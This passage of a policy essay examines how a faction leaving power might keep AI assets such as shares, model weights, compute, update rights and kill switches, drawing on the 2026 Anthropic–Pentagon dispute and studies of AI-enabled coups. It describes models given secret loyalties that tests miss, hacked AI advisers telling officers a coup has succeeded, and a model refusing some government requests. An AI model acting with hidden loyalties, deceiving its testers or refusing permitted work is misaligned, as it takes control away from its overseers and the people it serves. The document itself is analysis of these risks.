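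OpenAI's reported offer was much smaller. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman and other executives had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* adds that rivals such as Google and Meta would have had to match the offer.

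Altman presented the stake as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI. The stake could also have won goodwill from a government that was then delaying the release of new models. Engadget notes that Trump stopped calling for the head of the chipmaker Intel to resign once the government took 10 per cent of the company.

In October, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its stock to a fund of its own, subject to stockholders' approval, with a possible further 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund may support charities, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers affected by AI, but may not use its equity for lobbying or political contributions. Although the money is for public purposes, the public gets no say in the company, because the fund is a wholly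 owned subsidiary and its shares carry no votes.

The most serious legal objection to Sanders's bill is that it would take private property for public use without the just compensation that the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the law professor Ilya Somin, who argues that the transfer would still be a taking if it were called a tax. Supporters can reply that Congress has wide power to tax and that courts seldom treat a tax as a taking. But a levy of half a company, payable only in voting shares, looks more like a way to acquire companies than to raise revenue. The objection has little force against a 5 per cent stake that a company offers freely.

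Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that any such offer is entirely voluntary, since the government also awards the company contracts and approves its data centres. They also worry that a government with shares in a company would regulate it less strictly, favour it over smaller rivals or influence what its models may say. The Decoder adds that a government shareholder would be tempted to rescue the company with public money if it failed. Without voting rights, the government would find it harder to dictate what models say, but it would still be tempted to protect its investment.

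Sanders is right that public influence over a company may require voting rights, but his critics also have a point. If, in an exit bargain, a successor takes those rights while the outgoing faction keeps a large share of the profits, the people regulating the company will be in business with the people they replaced.

### Whether shares would keep a faction peaceful

The takings objection also suggests that a promise to let the faction keep its shares is easier to believe than a promise of immunity. A court may regard an amnesty as an obstacle to justice, as courts in Latin America eventually did, but courts routinely protect property. If pension funds and other companies own the same class of share, they will object to a measure that lowers its value, which helps protect the faction even if they have no particular sympathy for it.

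A successor can still reduce the value of the shares without seizing or taxing them, by cancelling government contracts or delaying permission to release a model. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, in which the government owned no stake, to block access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later allowed the company to restore it.

Shares could also make the faction less willing to fight. Take again the faction whose attempt to regain power by force would be worth 15 to it, and suppose it leaves with shares worth 65. Let s be the fraction of their value that it could expect to keep after an attempt. It then loses (1 − s) × 65 by trying, and an attempt makes sense only if that loss is less than 15. The smallest holding that would deter it is

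15 / (1 − s).

| Fraction kept after an attempt (s) | Loss on a holding of 65 | Smallest holding that deters an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 19 |
| 60% | 26 | 38 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 150 |

Shares in a company whose customers and data centres are all in the country might belong in the top row, but money in a foreign bank belongs in the bottom row, where even 65 does not deter the faction.

The last column also shows how far a successor could cut the holding before an attempt became worthwhile. In the top row, the successor could take more than two-thirds of the shares and still be safe. Wealth that ties the faction closely to peace is therefore also the easiest for a successor to plunder, unless the courts or other shareholders prevent it. A faction that could get 60 by staying in power would not leave for 19, or even for 38, so shares are more likely to satisfy a company founder than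 a dictator.

### What the money could buy

At the offer price, each Anthropic founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. The Tech Portal, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, almost entirely on computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. If all seven founders could sell at the offer price, their combined $140 billion would cover about two years of payments at that rate. A private group with that much money could not keep up with a leading developer for long, but it could probably rent enough compute to run a capable model on a large scale, if it had one. Its wealth might also grow faster than the wider economy.

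Money can also buy political influence. AI companies already spend on politics, and Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy. An outgoing faction could use the same methods to elect politicians who would restore its old powers. It could be a mistake for a successor to ban all such spending, because a political party lets an old elite defend its interests without an army. Limiting the amount and requiring full disclosure would leave the faction that option.

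A rich faction could also hire armed guards. This is more worrying where the state is weak, as it was in Yemen, than where guards need licences and have to obey the police.

Wealthy people may not want to do any of this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Such a pledge would reduce the private fortune a successor had to worry about, but the donors might still choose the charities, and charities can fund policy campaigns.

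### Conditions on the shares

Non-voting shares are the simplest safeguard. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, and each company's whole stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so large investors will evidently accept shares without votes. The main drawback for the seller is that she can no longer resist directors who act against her. If they doubled the number of shares by selling new ones to a friend for almost nothing, a 10 per cent stake would become 5 per cent. She would therefore want the right to buy new shares in proportion to her holding, and the right to receive the same price per share as voting shareholders in any takeover. A successor could grant both rights without giving her any influence over the models.

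Class N shares generally turn back into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the seller gets the price of a share with a vote. But a buyer who looks unrelated may be acting for the faction, so the successor would need the right to find out who was really buying and to refuse the sale.

Limits on resale can make it slower to turn shares into compute or weapons. Anthropic's founders may not sell most of their holdings for up to 365 days after the listing, a common restriction that protects the share price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. That drop cut the value of the founders' combined holding of about 1.7 billion shares by about $24 billion, and they could have done little about it. An outgoing faction under a ten-year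 restriction would face that risk for much longer, so it would ask for more shares to compensate. The restriction would also have to cover borrowing, because a bank will lend against shares that their owner cannot sell.

A successor could instead pay the faction from a diversified fund of shares in many companies. The faction would then gain little from changing the rules to favour its old company, and would have no special claim on that company's staff. The seller would give up the chance that her company grows faster than the rest, and might owe tax on the exchange. She would also need buyers for her shares. Anthropic's founders sold just over 23 million shares in the offering, about 1.4 per cent of their holdings. Selling the rest at once would require buyers for nearly twice the $81.3 billion that the record-breaking offering raised, so the price would probably fall unless the state bought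 the shares itself or spread the sale over years.

The faction and the successor would also disagree about where to keep the fund. A fund abroad would be hard for the successor to seize, but the faction could expect to keep most of it after an attempt to retake power, as in the bottom row of the table. If the successor controlled the fund, the faction would have more to lose, but it would depend on another promise from a government it does not trust. One compromise is to give the fund to an independent trustee at home who must pay the faction every year and can stop only if a court finds that the faction has broken the bargain.

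## Continued control of model weights and compute

A faction that leaves power with AI systems it can run itself doesn't need a court or a trustee to protect what it kept, as it would if it had kept shares. This concession is therefore similar to letting a departing general keep command of his army. But control of AI consists of several powers that different people can hold, and some are much more dangerous to grant than others.

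### The layers of control

| Layer | Who might hold it | What it is worth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, a cloud company that hosts the model, a customer with an installed copy, or a thief | Nothing until the holder finds compute, though the file is cheap to keep and copy |
| Compute | Cloud companies, the state, or a developer with its own data centres | It can run any other model the holder can get, or earn rent |
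| Instructions | Users with accounts and, above them, whomever the developer trained the model to put first | It lasts only while someone else keeps the system running |
| Updates | Whoever trains and approves the next version | It does not affect the version already running |
| The off switch | Whoever controls the servers, the electricity, the network or the access keys | It can stop the system's work but cannot direct it |

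Running an AI system requires the weights, enough compute and the authority to give instructions, but a faction can stop one by controlling any single thing it cannot work without. A faction that wants to use the system itself therefore has to ask for all three, which is easy to recognise, while one that mainly wants to be able to threaten its successor can ask for control of one essential part, a request that may look modest.

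Weights also differ from compute because the faction may still have a copy after a successor seizes them, whereas it loses any data centre the successor takes over. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit internet connection could carry out of a building in under fifteen minutes.

Someone with a model's weights and some compute can also retrain the model, and may be able to change whom it obeys. Retraining changes only that copy, so retraining a copy on his own servers would not give a former president any power over the copies in the ministries.

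### Systems the faction would run itself

The largest reservation would be a complete system, with the weights, a data centre to run them on and staff loyal to the faction. The faction could then break into computer networks, watch its opponents, run businesses or plan a return to power without anyone's permission. The successor could cut off the site's electricity, its network cables or its supply of new chips. If the electricity were cut, generators could keep the site running for as long as the faction could get fuel.

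The closest military parallel is the Republican Guard under Saleh's son, a force with its own bases and a commander who answered to the family. A data centre is easier to find and surround than an army spread around a country, so a successor might have a better chance of seizing it. But the successor would have to act quickly, because the faction could send the weights elsewhere before troops got inside.

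A faction might instead keep a copy of the weights without any dedicated compute. A company could give ordinary reasons for wanting this, such as the money it had spent on the model. The arrangement is less safe than it sounds, because the faction could rent compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a server costs $20 an hour and can run 50 copies of the model at once. A thousand servers would then run 50,000 copies for about $175 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of what one Anthropic founder's shares were worth at the offer price. A faction that kept both the weights and a large shareholding could therefore assemble a complete system, even though each might look harmless on its own.

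The successor could require domestic cloud companies to identify their customers and refuse to serve the faction. It would have much less influence over providers abroad, particularly in a country whose government wanted the faction back in power, so the faction might still be able to rent the compute to run its models. The successor would also struggle to prove that the faction had no copies of the model weights beyond the one it declared.

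A guaranteed share of public compute would be closer to the Chilean army's copper money. The faction could run whatever models it had on the state's machines, and perhaps rent out the time it didn't need. But the successor would own the data center and could slow the service, inspect the work or turn the machines off, so the guarantee would be little more than a written promise. The faction would probably demand secrecy, and a successor that agreed would be hosting a system it could not monitor.

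The agreement's wording would matter too. If the faction had a right to 10 per cent of a data centre's capacity over a year and could choose when to use it, it could take over the whole data centre for about five weeks. A successor could prevent this by capping the share the faction could use at any one time. The successor could also give the faction only the guaranteed minimum, as Aylwin did with Chile's military budget, while building new data centres outside the agreement.

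### Powers over systems the state runs

A faction could also stop running AI systems itself but keep some authority over the ones its successor uses. Suppose a treasury depends on a model to detect fraud, and only the faction may release new versions. Criminals find a way to trick the model. The faction has a repaired version but says that approving it will take months, and mentions in the same meeting that it is unhappy about a corruption inquiry. The treasury can keep using the flawed version, turn it off or find a replacement. The faction has not touched the running system or made a threat that a court would recognise.

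The faction could also release a version that behaves differently from the old one, perhaps with a secret loyalty that tests would miss. The successor could refuse the update if the bargain gave it that right, but like Aylwin with promotions, it could only reject what was proposed, not choose an alternative. Control over promotions can take ten years to determine who commands the army. Control over updates could change what the state's systems do at the next replacement, which may be only months away.

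The last form is a veto, which could cover either use or shutdown. A veto over shutdown would stop the successor from turning off a system that the faction wants to keep running. Its military counterpart is the rule that stopped Chile's presidents from dismissing Pinochet before 1998. The successor would still be physically able to turn the system off, so the veto would depend on law and on the successor's fear of how the faction might respond to a violation.

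A veto over use lets the faction forbid some of what the state wants to do with a system. If the bargain lists the forbidden uses, the veto creates a reserved domain with known limits. If the bargain lets the faction object to anything "unsafe" without defining the word, the veto is closer to the tutelary power of Chile's army.

The value of a veto over use depends on how the faction can enforce it. A contract clause works only if the state obeys it or a court forces it to. Training the model to refuse certain tasks is stronger because it doesn't need a court, though the state may be able to retrain the model or use another one. A live switch is stronger still. If the system stops unless the faction renews an access key each day, the faction can also interrupt work unrelated to the forbidden use.

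### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows how a provider can hold power over users by being able to cut off their service. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink for communications and drone video. Ukraine had the terminals, but SpaceX ran the satellites and decided where the terminals would connect.

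How SpaceX used that power is still in dispute. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally reported that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported that in a different episode, in late September 2022, Musk had cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including part of the Kherson region. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

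Even by Musk's account of Crimea, he decided whether a Ukrainian naval attack would have a Starlink connection. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink with drones. SpaceX had more bargaining power because Ukraine could not compel a foreign company to act and no other service could replace Starlink on that scale.

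SpaceX had less leverage over the United States than over Ukraine, because it is based in the United States and the government is a major customer. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine under a contract, which made the service depend less on Elon Musk's willingness to donate it. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators, in talks about Ukraine's minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access to Starlink. Musk denied this. If the report was right, the supplier's home government could also use the threat of a cutoff.

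A successor government would have America's legal powers over a faction that stayed in the country. But if its forces had no other system, it could be as dependent as Ukraine.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a much weaker kind of veto. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two because it thought the model was not safe for either purpose.

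The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary in charge of the Pentagon, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

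Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Both orders gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude.

The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The District Court found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once a copy was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see users' instructions, alter the copy or shut it down. It could not send a patch either. It would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would test before it replaced the old one. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping them.

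Once Anthropic had delivered the model, it had no control over the compute, the instructions or the off switch, but it still decided what the next version would be like. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledges that the company can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon before deployment, but not after.

In a separate case under a different law, the federal appeals court in Washington gave more weight to that earlier stage when two of three judges upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but said the label depended on what the company did, not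 why. At the hearing in May, a government lawyer had raised the possibility of restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Models sometimes refuse government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The District Court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. It also noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias. That criticism is fair on the record before the court, but tests are less reassuring when the designer wants to deceive the tester. An outgoing faction might have a reason to do so, although Anthropic had no evident one.

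The legal outcome was still uncertain in late November. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

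Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument would be stronger against an exit bargain, because an outgoing faction would want to make it hard for its successor to switch suppliers. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted two limits on a customer it could have walked away from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

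On the whole, the state had more leverage. It cancelled an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the split. But winning also had a downside for the state. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as a sign of what it could lose by excluding the company.

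The Pentagon could also take six months to replace Claude because Claude kept working in the meantime. If Anthropic had been able and willing to shut Claude off, the Pentagon would have had to manage without it while looking for a replacement. Trump seems to have worried about something similar, since he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out.

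The Pentagon might have avoided some of this by buying stronger rights in advance. In August 2025 it had published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in that strategy. A successor with a legal right to keep and modify the weights would be in a better position than one with only a licence to use the model, provided it also had people who knew how to do so.

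### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used its power to cut off access to AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an export control order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. The models had been on the market for three days, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

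The government did not explain its concern in detail in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the method turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of leading models. Anthropic complied anyway, and the government later allowed it to restore access.

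The government got Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos without holding the model's weights or running its servers. It could rely on Anthropic to obey because the company had offices, staff and customers in the United States and a great deal to lose. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order was prompted by conversations between officials and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon did not discuss the conversations but said that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it compute. A successor might likewise learn what a faction was doing from the company hosting the faction's models, which is a reason to prefer that the faction rent its compute from a company with no loyalty to the faction.

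The order is the clearest case of the state having the stronger position, but it has limits as a precedent. It stopped access but left the weights where they were, and a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped someone with a hidden copy abroad from running it. The order also cut off customers whom the government had no wish to restrict, and it would have done far more damage if hospitals or army units had already depended on those models.

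### Whether a state can always overpower a company

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a general reason to think that the state will win such contests. In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), a work-in-progress note, he considers what would happen if one project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and then improved it very quickly. He thinks the project could become a world government in practice, but argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to do so, because its own government starts with far more military and police power. That government can also monitor the company and, once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, take control by force or threaten to.

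The disputes of 2026 mostly support this. Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, stopped selling two of its best models on the evening it received a letter. But the argument assumes that the state's power does not depend on the company. Police and soldiers need communications, intelligence and supplies to take over a data centre. If they get these through the company's systems, the company may be able to slow the operation or learn about it in advance. Armed machines that obeyed the supplier would weaken the state's position further.

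How far this goes depends on how quickly the state could replace the system. Let D be what the state loses in each month without it, and let T be the number of months it needs to get a replacement working. A supplier with a live switch can then threaten a loss of

D × T.

Suppose D, the harm to the state from each month without the system, is 5. If a replacement takes six months, the total harm is 30, and the state would do better to accept a demand that does 20 units of harm than to lose the system. If a tested alternative can take over in two weeks, the total is only 2.5 and the state can refuse. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out what the state could do to punish the supplier and the chance that a state which gives in once will face another demand. But it explains why the Pentagon could dismiss Anthropic while Ukraine could not dismiss SpaceX.

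MacAskill's other two conditions may also fail. Monitoring requires inspectors who understand what they see, and a government that has handed technical work to the company may have few of them left. The point at which a company became too powerful may be clear only in hindsight, especially if its systems improve quickly. A government that acts too early looks as though it is punishing a lawful business, as the California court found in Anthropic's case, and judges may stop it.

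A successor could seize a company's servers and weights in an afternoon and still need engineers to keep the models running. It could order them to work, as Hegseth suggested doing under the Defense Production Act, but it would struggle to tell a reluctant engineer's mistakes from sabotage. Offering the staff pay and immunity might be more useful than seizing the servers and weights.

The argument is least reassuring when the outgoing faction is the government. MacAskill says the constraints on a company do not bind a government-led project, because the government is the one with the power to step in. An autocrat who had built AI into his police and army, and kept control of it when he left, would hold part of the force his successor would need to take that control back. A company founder starts with no force of her own, so a successor that still has independent police and a working alternative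 to her models could let her keep much more control.

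## Armed force that does not depend on soldiers' consent

Pinochet and Saleh could use force only if enough soldiers were willing to obey them. Reserved AI control could be more dangerous than command autonomy because a faction might be able to use armed machines without persuading anyone to fight.

### Why officers wait for one another

A coup usually starts with a small part of the army and succeeds if the rest joins in or stays out of the way. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

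Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They looked after themselves and their soldiers by backing whoever seemed likely to win. Singh therefore rejects the idea that a coup is a kind of election among officers. He also rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins. Both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so they are reluctant to wreck it and tend to surrender or flee when things go badly.

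Suppose a capital has ten battalions, and each commander will support a coup only if he expects at least six of the ten, including his own, to support it. With the same opinions of the government, the commanders will all join if they all expect everyone to join, and none will join if they all expect nobody to. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Singh finds that senior generals succeed more often than junior officers, because they have the connections and authority to make that claim believable.

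Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the theory in general but thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station and broadcast their success, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Officers in both countries may still have been guessing what other officers would do, but the emperor's order and the Turkish crowds changed those guesses.

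### Gunners who would not fire

Leaders may give up on force merely because they expect soldiers to refuse. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take power in August 1991 had far more troops than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. According to Orbach, the hardliners called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment because they were almost certain the troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

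In the Philippines in February 1986, an officer did refuse an order, though not openly. Ferdinand Marcos had claimed victory in a fraudulent election, and his defence minister and a senior general rebelled with a few hundred soldiers in two military camps in Manila. Huge crowds gathered to protect them. On 24 February, Marcos's commanders ordered Colonel Braulio Balbas, whose marines had artillery within easy range, to shell the rebel headquarters. Balbas stalled, even when his superiors repeated the order, saying that he was still positioning his guns and looking for maps. That morning, helicopter crews whom the government had expected to attack the camp had landed inside it and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the next day.

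Subordinates like Balbas can refuse at little risk by acting slowly, and a ruler may not find out that they will do so until he needs them. But soldiers often obey. Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989, and Chile's army carried out years of repression under Pinochet. The need for soldiers' consent makes violence a less reliable way to take or keep power, but does not rule it out.

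### Machines with one master

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to work. In Forethought's April 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. AI systems loyal to one person would obey him without pay, promotion or a cause. If AI could also do strikers' work, strikes would be much less effective against a new ruler. He could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power.

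The study points out that a ruler wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening. Singh's theory suggests a further reason. If robots loyal only to the plotter replace five of the ten battalions in the earlier example, each of the five remaining human commanders can count on five battalions supporting the coup before anyone has spoken. His own battalion would make six, so he does best to join whatever he thinks the other four will do, and the outcome in which everybody stays in barracks is no longer possible.

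This assumes that commanders know whom the robots obey and care only about being on the winning side. Orbach criticises the second assumption. If the robots' loyalty were secret, the plotter would gain surprise but could not win over the other commanders in advance.

Machines would also raise a faction's coup value. For the faction in the earlier example, which valued power at 60, it was 15. If loyal machines raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and cut the cost from 15 to 5, because fewer of the faction's own people would die or desert, it would be

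0.8 × 60 − 5 = 43.

The successor would have to leave the faction with almost three times as much to keep it from fighting. These figures are invented, but both changes raise this amount.

In their study for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that AI would need "capabilities far beyond those we see today" to notably increase the risk of coups. It would have to surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, planning and hacking, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The danger from singular loyalty also depends on governments and armies using these systems widely. The researchers thought AI this capable was plausible within five or ten years, though they acknowledged broad disagreement. They did not assume that one company would dominate AI or that the country would be a dictatorship.

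Armies have reasons not to buy machines that would obey an illegal order, but they may also distrust machines that decide what is illegal. According to the study, the military AI of 2025 was designed only to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping its use lawful. If an army removed the operators without changing the design, it would lose the only people in a position to object.

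Unlike an autocrat who had already automated his army, a company founder would have to build this kind of force. Forethought imagines a chief executive whose robot workforce secretly builds an army of small drones after the government tries to break up his company. At present, building a private army takes so many people and so much time that someone would notice. A founder who kept a data centre but had no automated factories would still face that problem.

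### Hacking tests and physical force

Some of the best public evidence on what AI can do without human help comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated computer networks for AI agents to attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called "The Last Ones", in which an agent has to steal data from a protected database on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent must navigate the network, steal credentials and move between machines, and a mistake at one stage can keep it from reaching the next.

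AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

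The newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a second test, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The earlier version got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so its failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

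These networks were easier targets than those of a well-run ministry or army. They were small and had no active defenders, the agent started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results also date from the spring of 2026, and developers have released newer models since, so they are better treated as a minimum for what AI could do by the end of the year.

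They provide very little evidence about physical force. Cooling Tower comes closest, but an agent that can disrupt a simulated plant cannot occupy a ministry or guard a prisoner. Hacking would give a faction an armed force only if the army already had armed robots to take over.

Hacking might help a faction much sooner as a way to influence what officers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser. Plotters break into it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad military support. This would serve the same purpose as a radio announcement, except that each officer would hear it from an adviser he trusted. Erdoğan's phone call is a reason to doubt that this would be enough, because the plotters would also have to stop officers from hearing a different story elsewhere. Still, this kind of coup doesn't require robot soldiers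 or superhuman AI weapons designers.

### The people machines still need

A faction with automated weapons would still depend on people, though fewer of them would be soldiers. Its data centres would need electricity, cooling and technicians to replace failed parts, and its drones would need charging, repairs and ammunition. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and they rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The people who do this work could all refuse to help, but some refusals would take much longer than others to have an effect. The times below are rough guesses.

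| What the faction needs | Who could withhold it | When it would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | Power station and grid staff | Within hours, or days if it has generators |
| Repairs to servers and drones | Technicians | Within weeks or months |
| New chips | Foreign manufacturers | After a year or more |

The Soviet coup collapsed in three days, and Marcos fled on the fourth day of the rebellion against him. A chip embargo would be too slow to stop anyone from taking power that quickly, although it could make power harder to keep. The embargo would also have to come from people the faction couldn't threaten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

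Power station staff could act in time if they understood what was happening and were brave enough. But a faction that depends on 200 technicians instead of the 20,000 soldiers it once needed can pay each of them far more and watch them more closely. Each technician is also harder to replace, though, and can do more damage by leaving. It isn't clear which effect would matter more.

Forethought expects robots to take over much of this work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production could bring below $1. But it adds that building robots that match people at every task would require significant technical progress. Until then, a faction can reduce its dependence on soldiers faster than on engineers.

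### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

The people who design and train a machine decide whom it will obey. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which follow the law only when breaking it would do their employer more harm than good. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit for the same kind of reason, to avoid being stopped by the police.

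In one fictional scenario, a president who is losing an election secretly orders military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human team might have included someone who refused the order or later testified in return for a lighter sentence. With AI agents, the president doesn't have to worry about this, and she may be able to erase their memory of the order.

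O'Keefe and colleagues care most about agents obeying basic criminal and constitutional law. Their proposal does not require obedience to every minor rule, and it would let an agent take some legal risks. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from punishment afterwards. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that before giving agents official power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when someone tells them not to.

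If this worked, machines could be a better safeguard than soldiers. If five of the ten battalions consisted of robots that were certain to refuse to join a coup, a plotter could never get the six he needs, and a human commander who understood this would have no reason to join him. Whether automation makes the coup easy or prevents it therefore depends on how the robots are designed.

A disputed handover would be a hard test for such machines. Two people may both claim to be president, and each may have a court on his side. Balbas could decide not to shell a camp surrounded by civilians without first deciding who had won the election. A machine that must follow lawful orders would have to determine which claimant could give them. Forethought tentatively suggests the simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to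 deal with any armed revolt, so their ability to refuse orders would remain a partial check.

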